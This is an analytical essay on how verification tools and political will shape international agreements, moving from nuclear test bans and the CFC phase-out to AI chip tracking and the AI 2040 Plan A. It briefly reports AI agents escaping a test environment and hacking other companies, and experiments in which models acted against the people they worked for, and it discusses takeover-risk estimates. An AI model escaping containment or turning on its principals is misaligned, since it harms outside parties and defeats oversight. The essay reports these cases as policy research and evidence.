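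Better detection can therefore make up for fewer inspections, and advances in seismology did help the Americans reduce the number they requested. But more accurate seismometers did little to ease Soviet leaders' fear that inspectors would spy, or to help President Kennedy win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where some members thought even seven inspections were too few.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so they no longer had to agree on inspections. This explains what the treaty covered, but not why they signed it that year, since the United States had detected the first Soviet atmospheric test in 1949 and the Soviet Union had already rejected similar partial bans.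 The changes since then were mostly political, including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. After the treaty, the Americans and the Soviets carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. Scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly it shortened. The scientists used this rate to calculate the size of the explosion and compared the result with seismic estimates. The two governments agreed on verification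 rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

The experiment answered the objection that had held up the treaty, so it is good evidence that a technical result can make agreement possible. But many seismologists already thought they could measure Soviet tests well enough, and the Soviet Union let foreign scientists onto its test site only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and relations improved. The treaty also still allowed both sides to test bombs ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

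The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Scientists in Geneva had spent 20 years designing and trying out a worldwide monitoring system, the kind of preparation Critch recommends. Most of the 321 planned stations now work. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton.

But the treaty takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over doubts about verification. In 2012, a panel of the US National Academies found that detection had improved a great deal since that vote, but the Senate did not take the treaty up again. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 countries that had not ratified. Until the treaty takes effect, its inspectors have no right to visit the site of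 a suspicious event.

### Substitutes for CFCs

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Both critics and admirers of the treaty often say that it succeeded because substitutes were available, but historians disagree about whether they were.

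Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* that governments set their targets before industry had substitutes for CFCs, and that companies invested in finding them because they knew CFC sales would fall. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont, the largest producer, supported regulation because it expected to lead a profitable market in substitutes. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), found little evidence that DuPont had substitutes waiting. He gives much of the credit for later, deeper cuts to expert panels under the protocol, where industry engineers discovered that they could stop using CFCs faster than they had thought.

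The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes with those on similar chemicals, and found that patents and articles on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987. This supports Benedick's order of events, though patents and articles are a measure of research, not of whether companies could already buy the substitutes they needed.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a substitute. Chemical companies had identified promising compounds in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when American regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986, DuPont said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It still had to develop a manufacturing process and test the chemicals for toxicity, and refrigerator makers had to redesign their machines. So negotiators in 1987 had candidates and a credible timetable,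 but few finished products. This is encouraging for Critch's purposes, because it means researchers can legitimise a demand well before anyone can fulfil it.

New evidence about the ozone layer also mattered. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, but when governments signed the protocol, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. In March 1988, DuPont refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and nine days after that DuPont said it would stop. Substitutes for CFCs are unlikely to have improved much in those few weeks. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

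### Locating AI chips

American export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping chips through other countries. Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is a poor way to check where a chip is, because people can fake its signals and the walls of data centres often block them. Some experts prefer to measure delay. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds,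 the chip is within about 400 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away.

A smuggler can make the chip reply late, but not early. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer in Singapore could answer for it. The method fails if the smuggler extracts the key, and it works less well near a border.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report, estimated that a system to verify chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a tracking law, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. A study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found this kind of check the most efficient and economical, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, but it reveals smuggling only after it has happened and doesn't let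 anyone switch off the chip.

Nvidia's customers can use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers roughly 0.5 percent of them.

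Members of both parties introduced the proposed law, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. If Foster is right, this is close to the behaviour Critch predicted, in which an industry denies that it can meet a demand until someone shows otherwise. Trade associations also wanted engineers to validate the technology at global scale before any law required it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, and companies do have little reason to deploy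 tracking worldwide until a law makes them.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

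The House committee's version gives the department a year and asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The department can therefore require only what engineers can do by that day, which is the kind of direct link between research and legislation that Critch hopes for. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could settle for periodic inspections, which would let a company hide the evidence if it knew when inspectors were coming.

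Politics explains the recent progress better than engineering does. The method had existed for more than a year before Congress came this close to requiring it. On 29 October, The New York Times reported on a close relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of a Singapore company that faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. Huang admitted in November to an affair with her, resigned, and returned 11 days later. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the scandal strengthened support in both parties for tighter export controls. On 30 November, just before Huang was due to appear in Congress, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. A year earlier, the company had successfully lobbied to keep a different chip bill out of the defence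 package.

Even without a tracking method, Congress could have banned more chip sales, which another bill in the package would do. The method gave Congress a milder option, because a seller that can show where its chips are has a better case for being allowed to export them.

### Checking large training runs

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would also have to check how people use AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into verifying what developers declare and looking for what they leave out.

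Inspectors could verify a declared training run by having a secure computer repeat parts of it and compare the results with the developer's records. If a developer had falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 segments, inspectors who repeated 60 segments chosen at random would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that was false. The secure computer would have to keep the developer's code and data secret, because few governments would let a rival's inspectors copy their best AI model.

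Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips did any undeclared work. Power meters could help them estimate how much computing the chips did in total, and devices on the network cables could record what the chips sent each other. A hidden data centre would have no such devices, so inspectors would depend on satellites, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find it.

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they said that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and that without substantial progress in research, a determined cheat could probably get around the chip-based checks and external devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that software can recognise training from a chip's activity when the operator cooperates, but that nobody had systematically tested it on operators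 who disguise their work. Researchers are now producing data for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in H200 chips, including some in which training was hidden within work declared as something else.

Methods that rely on people need less new technology. In May, the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

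Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Satellites can reliably detect a facility that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that needs 80 megawatts today would need only 10 in three years and could go undetected. Test-ban monitors did not have this problem, because a 5-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much now as it did in 1958, so each advance in seismology made cheating harder.

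New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of an agreement, since they could track later ones from the factory. But the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips are unknown, and that number could grow while governments wait for better methods. They also leave out commercial and legal obstacles and disputes over sovereignty, which is where the argument over Soviet inspections stalled.

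### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they are asking the government to prepare these tools and are not calling for a slowdown now.

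The signatories are in effect making Critch's argument, since they think the world cannot agree to slow down without a way to do it. They are unusually well placed to make that argument, because a company can hardly dismiss a demand as ignorant when its own chief scientist has signed it.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of rapid development, then said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The attack did not improve anyone's ability to verify an agreement, so Altman seems to have changed his tone because his beliefs changed. It is less clear that the attack prompted the letter, since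 the letter's organisers probably began work on it earlier.

The US government had already shown that it would restrict AI models when their capabilities alarmed it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding that it had similar capabilities. The government didn't need a treaty to impose these restrictions because both companies are American.

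Since the letter, Congress and the Commerce Department have done more about chips than about pacing. On 16 November, the department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills and investigate serious failures. Lau and colleagues also report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

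Trahan's bill comes closest to addressing the letter's main concern, but it is still a draft and would apply only in the United States. None of these measures sets up the international effort the signatories asked for. The chip rules may make that effort harder, because their purpose is to hold China back, and China would have to help design any tools it was expected to trust.

### Tools, demonstrations and timing

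A new tool can make an agreement feasible, and a demonstration can make governments want one. The evidence suggests that demonstrations better explain when governments and companies act. The Soviet Union rejected a partial test ban and later accepted one that relied on much the same detection methods. DuPont refused to give up CFCs, then reversed its decision within weeks. Congress took up chip tracking seriously after a scandal. In each case, people changed their minds while the technology stayed nearly the same. By contrast, detection improved greatly for the comprehensive test ban, but the political result in the Senate did not change.

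These are a few well-known cases, and other events coincided with each demonstration. The 1988 experiment is also a clear exception, because it helped settle an old dispute. But the two governments already wanted to settle it, and tools seem to matter most when governments already want a settlement. Tools also affect what an agreement can cover, as the exclusion of underground tests in 1963 shows.

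Researchers still have a good reason to develop tools before governments want them. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could make rival states willing to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but that those states might insist on verification. Scientists spent 20 years preparing the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. If governments become willing to limit AI for only a year or two after an accident, they will have to use whatever verification methods are ready.

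A demonstration can also push governments in the wrong direction. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded within months by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. An AI that made a spectacular discovery in physics might persuade one government that AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated, and another that it must be the first to build a more powerful one.

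## What technology-based AI plans ask of institutions

Some researchers' comprehensive plans for getting through the arrival of very capable AI rely heavily on new technology. Four of these plans differ greatly in how many people would have to cooperate. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want computers that run only programs with a proof of safety. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants inventors to concentrate on technology that helps defenders. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry want AI to rewrite important old software in safer languages. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to slow AI down together and check on each other with equipment that engineers haven't finished.

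| Plan | Technical output | Who must adopt it | How many | What its authors expect otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems (2023) | Proofs about AI systems, and chips that refuse to run anything unproven | Chip makers and AI developers, probably under government orders | Nearly all | No guarantee of control over AGI |
| Defensive acceleration (2023) | Vaccines, air filters, secure software and similar protections | Anyone who wants protection | Each adopter helps a little | Technology that drifts towards disaster or concentrated power |
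| The Great Refactor (2025) | Old C and C++ code translated into Rust | A funder, then each program's maintainers and users | One funder, many maintainers | Attackers with AI exploiting old memory flaws |
| AI 2040: Plan A (2026) | Devices for monitoring chips and data centres | The US and Chinese governments, then other countries | Both at the start | Superintelligence around 2030, ending in extinction or rule by a few |

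### Chips that check proofs

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, published *Provably safe systems* in 2023. Their plan relies on the fact that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check, so people don't have to trust the AI that finds it. A developer first trains a neural network to do a task. Another AI works out the method the network has learned and writes it as an ordinary program. An AI then searches for a proof that this program meets a specification, and the hardware checks the proof before it runs the program. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only this approach guarantees control over AGI.

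But someone who wants to run an unproven AI can use a different chip, so the guarantee holds worldwide only if nearly every chip maker adopts the design or governments take the other chips off the market.

The specification is a problem too, because nobody knows how to state in mathematics that an AI must not harm people.

ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which pursues a similar but more modest version of this idea. An AI might propose a way to balance an electricity grid, along with evidence that a separate checker can test against a mathematical model of the grid. The grid's operator would use the proposal only if it passed. One operator could benefit from adopting this alone. The grid model would also need little information about human minds, so the job might suit human-model-free AI.

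ARIA originally planned to fund a new laboratory for the machine-learning side of the programme. In late 2025, after rapid progress in ordinary AI models, it dropped that part and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools. This seems sensible, but it makes the programme's strategic effect depend even more on other people. A safer power grid wouldn't require any AI developer to accept the same kind of check on a general-purpose model.

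### Defence first, with a brake in reserve

Buterin set out defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He thinks some technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that a world with more of these would be safer and freer. His examples include better ventilation, vaccines, secure operating systems and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce enough of them, so he wants inventors and funders to choose them deliberately.

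Defending against disease with technology such as air filters requires less of institutions than any of the other plans. An office that filters its air protects its staff from infection even if the office next door does nothing, and each new filter also slightly slows the spread of disease for everyone else. Much of the work is biology, physics and programming, which an AI could do while knowing little about people. If a safe science-only AI existed, it could probably be useful here soonest.

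Buterin conceded in a January 2025 follow-up that defences might not be ready if AGI arrived within a few years, and he added two measures. One was legal liability for those who make, deploy or use AI. The other, in case liability wasn't enough, was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's computers and leave another's running.

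That last feature removes one of the main reasons for a government to fear the system, but governments would still have to agree to it. Every maker of such hardware would have to include the chip, and the major powers would have to accept that three outside bodies could stop their machines. d/acc can spread one purchase at a time if AI arrives slowly, but its fallback for a fast arrival is nearly as hard to negotiate as Plan A.

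### Rewriting old code

Bradley and Sastry proposed the Great Refactor in 2025 for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want the US government to provide about $100 million to fund an organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. Google's experience with Android suggests that the translation would remove many of the most dangerous flaws.

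One funder could start translating C libraries into Rust without anyone else's agreement, and one good translation of a library would be enough for all its users. But someone has to maintain the translation once it is finished. Some of the volunteers who look after the C originals would receive a Rust version that they can't read, didn't ask for and would have to maintain for years. Project Glasswing has already shown how quickly free help from AI can overwhelm such volunteers. The new organisation could maintain its own version instead, but then every company that uses the library would have to decide to switch.

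In July 2026, the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used AI to help port it to a memory-safe language. This shows that a team can now rewrite a substantial working product this way. But Bun's developers were rewriting their own program and didn't have to persuade anyone else. The budget for a Great Refactor would have to cover a good deal of testing, explanation and long-term maintenance as well as the translation. Even if the refactor succeeded, it would not affect what the owners of dangerous AI models did with them.

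### An agreement between two rivals

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out Plan A, a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, rather than what it predicts they will do. In the story, the plan delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The whole plan depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029, as Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, points out in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026).

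Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped to write the plan, explains how the agreement could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. The two governments would tell the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would trace chips already sold through customer records and searches for the enormous data centres that house most of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of these chips, which would then move to licensed data centres where each side could monitor the other's work.

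The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The equipment would cost surprisingly little. In an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the estimate is less than $10 billion for the first hardware and an extra 0.1 to 1 percent on the price of each new data centre. Companies and governments would have to make much larger concessions. AI companies would have to publish how they train their models, and so give up their most valuable secrets. The United States would have to let China catch up. Both countries would have to arrange for data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it broke down. Kokotajlo wants this because the world might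 by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the agreement began, which would make a renewed race much faster.

Critics of *Plan A by AI 2040* worry that a failed agreement could be worse than none. The plan replies that the speed of the race may matter less than how much people have learned about alignment before the agreement fails. That answer is fair if the agreement lasts eight years but poor if it lasts two.

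It is also unclear how many countries have to take part. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries' consent would be a nice gesture but "isn't strictly necessary", because the important factories are in the United States, China, or client states that the two closely control. The Taiwanese government might not consider Taiwan a client state, and the plan requires Taiwanese factories to comply for a decade.

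Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones, so he expects slower American progress to slow China too. The first step would need one government instead of two, but a president who took it would have to defend it against people who say China is about to win.

### Ten years of good decisions

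The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that Plan A is likely, and the available estimates are rough. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project's members put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a range of 3 to 15 percent for the individual authors. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of the odds that policymakers would adopt the plan by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

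According to Friedman, the group also gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of failing or losing much of its force in its first decade. If the 5 to 20 percent covers only the signing of an agreement, the chance of getting one that works for ten years is about 3 to 10 percent. Even then, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but says the alternatives are worse.

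Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario meant to test a policy can't stipulate the political change the policy depends on. Astral Codex Ten admits that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while other countries act in their own interests. This seems acceptable for the first decision, because someone who recommends a policy has to be allowed to describe what happens if the reader follows the advice. But an agreement signed in 2029 must also survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036, and both countries' officials have to keep making good decisions about things that nobody has regulated before.

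A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* describes, unkindly but believably, how that might go. An Indian company publishes a paper about a new way to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics write to the American regulator to say that the model also seems smarter and that the paper leaves out too much. The regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they care about how a floating data centre affects fish. While it talks to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies copy the technique. Months later, some tests suggest that the new models are more likely to scheme, and the regulator has to persuade a busy president to threaten other countries over a test score few people understand.

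The commenter doubts that regulators could slow the improvement of algorithms by more than a factor of two in this way, and would rather have governments destroy a large share of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Inspectors can count these because they are physical objects. The commenter thinks that if the agreement later failed, it would still take 10 or 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading systems again.

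Kokotajlo replied that this was a variant of Plan S, a more drastic option that *AI 2040* also describes, and that it might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a larger advantage if nobody else had advanced AI. Although the commenter is pessimistic about governments, this proposal makes the larger political demand, because destroying the chip industry takes more courage than regulating it, even if it requires much less competence afterwards.

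Algorithms are also the weakest part of the plan's technical case. Astral Codex Ten concedes that no agreement can fully prevent cheating once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware. Plan A would partly address this by making all AI research public, so that companies gain less by investing in it. Another commenter on the announcement would instead ban sharing new methods, since most advances in AI have spread through publication. Kokotajlo objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

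Even the plan's supporters do not expect openness to be enough. The slowdown in algorithms is the hardest part of the plan to verify, and it also depends the most on regulators. A commenter who runs a podcast says that Romeo Dean, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, agreed that the main force of this slowdown "does in fact need to come from the regulatory side".

There is also disagreement about who should make the decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to letting a majority of nations, weighted by their bargaining power, judge what is safe. An agreement is supposed to narrow what countries can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does. If the strongest countries can still use their power to get their way, the others have little reason to sign.

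Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than to a treaty that both sides sign and then carry out separately. The two governments coordinated a war even though they distrusted each other and the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project throughout. This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate closely. But Germany was a common enemy that neither government could doubt, and many people doubt that AI is one. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development have already dismissed the plan's premise.

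### Is political will the bottleneck?

Segerie thinks the AI Futures Project treats political will as fixed, although people could work to increase it. He argues that a shortage of ideas is no longer the main constraint on AI safety, because good practices exist but companies don't follow them and governments don't require them to. He concludes that an extra hour of work now does more good spent on persuading officials than on research. His think tank does this kind of persuading, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

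By his estimate, most of the 100 to 1,000 most important policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and only about three who make personal sacrifices to push for safety. He also says that the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for each advocate, and would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. The 3.6 figure comes from Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who estimated 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. The center was an advocacy group that struggled to raise money, so this figure also needs some discounting.

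Segerie found that only one of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used the word "takeover". In the comments, a reader reported having an AI model go through all of them, and it found 108, or 7 percent, that raised the loss of control over AI or something similar. Segerie then had a model reread 64 of the most relevant submissions, and it found about nine that mentioned extinction or anything comparable. He was right that hardly any submissions mention extinction, but his original search made it look as though hardly any raised loss of control either.

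### What the safety ratings measure

Segerie's evidence that companies ignore good practices comes partly from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic had the highest score, 35 percent. A company that copied the best competitor's practice on each point would score 59 percent. Segerie calls these ratings current in his post, but in a Q&A he added a week later, he dates Anthropic's score to 2024. The ratings may therefore be weak evidence of what companies do now.

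Taken at face value, the scores support him only in part. Anthropic falls 65 points short of a perfect score. It could gain 24 of those points without new research, by copying practices that at least one other company already follows. The other 41 are for things that no company does well. Some of these may be feasible measures that every company has avoided, while others may be missing because nobody has worked out how to do them. The argument depends on which is more common, and we can't tell that from the overall score.

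One of Segerie's better examples is DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Screening is fairly cheap and the US government's AI plan mentioned it, but Segerie says that no law yet requires it. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris used to think that preventing AI from turning against people would take a deep new insight. He now thinks researchers know of about 40 measures, none of them very hard, that would probably deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will carry out. One reader recalled, without being sure, that Shlegeris was talking about AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence.

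### Greenblatt's plans and his revised estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, sorted possible futures by how much political will exists in them. In Plan A, governments make a strong international agreement, enforce it, and slow AI development. In Plan B, there is no such agreement, but the US government takes the danger seriously and tries to secure a lead that it can use for safety work. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to give up some of its lead. In Plan D, which is close to the present situation, even that company won't slow down, and perhaps ten people inside it are trying to put safety measures in place.

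Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. Segerie attributed most of this 84 percent reduction to political will. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and that its size would depend a lot on how well governments carried out the plan. Segerie read Greenblatt's newer figures, which use the definitions in *AI 2040*, as about 45 percent for Plan D and 19 percent for Plan A, a 58 percent reduction. A nearly ideal version of Plan A would have about half the risk of an ordinary one, or between 9 and 10 percent.

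So the original 7 percent was close to what Greenblatt would now expect if governments did almost everything right. Segerie answered that the quality of an international agreement depends largely on how much its members want it to work. This is partly true, but the officials in the story about the fish meant well and were still short of staff, time and ways to tell what a new technique had done.

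Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. This is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do, but it adds less weight to the estimates, because nobody has a record of forecasting takeovers or has seen an agreement like Plan A.

The figures also don't show that advocacy is a better use of time than research. Suppose that Plan A has a 10 percent chance of happening and that the world otherwise gets Plan D. If advocates raised the chance to 11 percent, they would lower the total risk by 0.38 percentage points on Greenblatt's old figures, and by 0.26 on the revised ones. Researchers could achieve the same 0.26-point reduction by lowering the risk under Plan D from 45 percent to about 44.7. It isn't obvious which is easier. The comparison between Plan A and Plan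 D shows how valuable a large change in political will would be, but a think tank deciding what its next employee should work on needs to compare small changes like these.

The estimate also mixes the two kinds of work, because Plan A lowers the risk partly by giving researchers more time. If they had nothing useful to do with ten extra years, the agreement would mainly postpone the danger.

### What no law can require

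Several readers thought Segerie had overstated how close the technical work is to finished. One doubted that today's best practices would address most of the risk. Segerie answered that he was talking about present and near-future AI, and that tests, incident reports and outside audits would also show whether those practices were failing. Another reader feared that AI systems that keep learning after release would make many existing tests useless. If so, advocates might spend years winning a law that requires outdated tests.

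Both sides accept that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably do what people want, so governments can't require developers to use a method for doing so. They can require developers to show that a system is safe before building it, but for superintelligence that would currently amount to a ban, which some people want. Those who want safe superintelligence eventually, including the AI Futures Project, need much more research whatever governments do.

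The answer is less clear for monitoring. Segerie considers the objection that political will may rise by itself after an alarming event, leaving verification as the real obstacle, and replies that the basic methods are already good enough to begin with. Astral Codex Ten gives a less optimistic estimate, that the equipment for Plan A is one or two years from being ready, and Kokotajlo is urging engineers to build it. A two-year delay is tolerable if the agreement comes in 2029, but it would be painful if a crisis made governments willing to agree next spring.

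In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that research and changes in state policy can make future agreements more likely by reducing the cost of verification and the security fears that go with it. Such research reduces the political will an agreement needs. But Harack expects severe political obstacles to any detailed control of AI in mobile devices such as weapons, however good the technology becomes.

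Less burdensome safety methods could have the same effect on companies. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* uses "tax" for whatever a developer loses by making its AI safe, such as speed, money or performance. If the tax is low enough, developers may accept it without a treaty, and the world needs less of the coordination that may be difficult or impossible. The post also warns that people may use a promising plan as an excuse to go ahead at full speed, which would make matters worse if the plan then failed.

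Segerie agrees with more of this than his title suggests. Some of the research he most wants is engineering that makes safety measures easier for companies to adopt. Anthropic has described how to train filters, called constitutional classifiers, that stop an AI model from helping with dangerous requests. More than a year later, he complains, there was still no ready-made version that a smaller company could install, so each safety team had to build its own. In the earlier model, V = T · A(T), building such a version would raise adoption without any persuasion. AI can increasingly do this sort of programming.

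Persuading policymakers also requires research. Segerie uses one paper in all his presentations to them, a study of experiments in which AI models acted against the people they were working for. He thinks it is the best available demonstration that leading models could be dangerous. An advocate with only the arguments of ten years ago would have a harder time.

But he doesn't expect demonstrations to work by themselves. Citing the activist Holly Elmore, he says an event changes people's minds about AI only if they already believe such an event would signal danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, officials he met became more worried about hacking but rarely about anything else, and some asked him whether it was all hype. He thinks someone has to prepare people before the event, and that one conversation won't be enough. In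 one experiment he mentions, ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, shifted opinions by only 0.08 standard deviations.

Segerie expects political will to matter more as AI improves, because AI can speed up research much more easily than agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes a more hopeful assumption in Plan A, that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters and politicians in the 2030s and so give governments the resolve to carry out the later stages. Segerie points out that people with excellent forecasting records are already raising the alarm and that most politicians ignore them. AI forecasters might do better if they were right often enough, in public, about things that voters care about. But they would have to understand politics and public opinion very well, so an AI that knows nothing about people could not do this part of Plan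 A.
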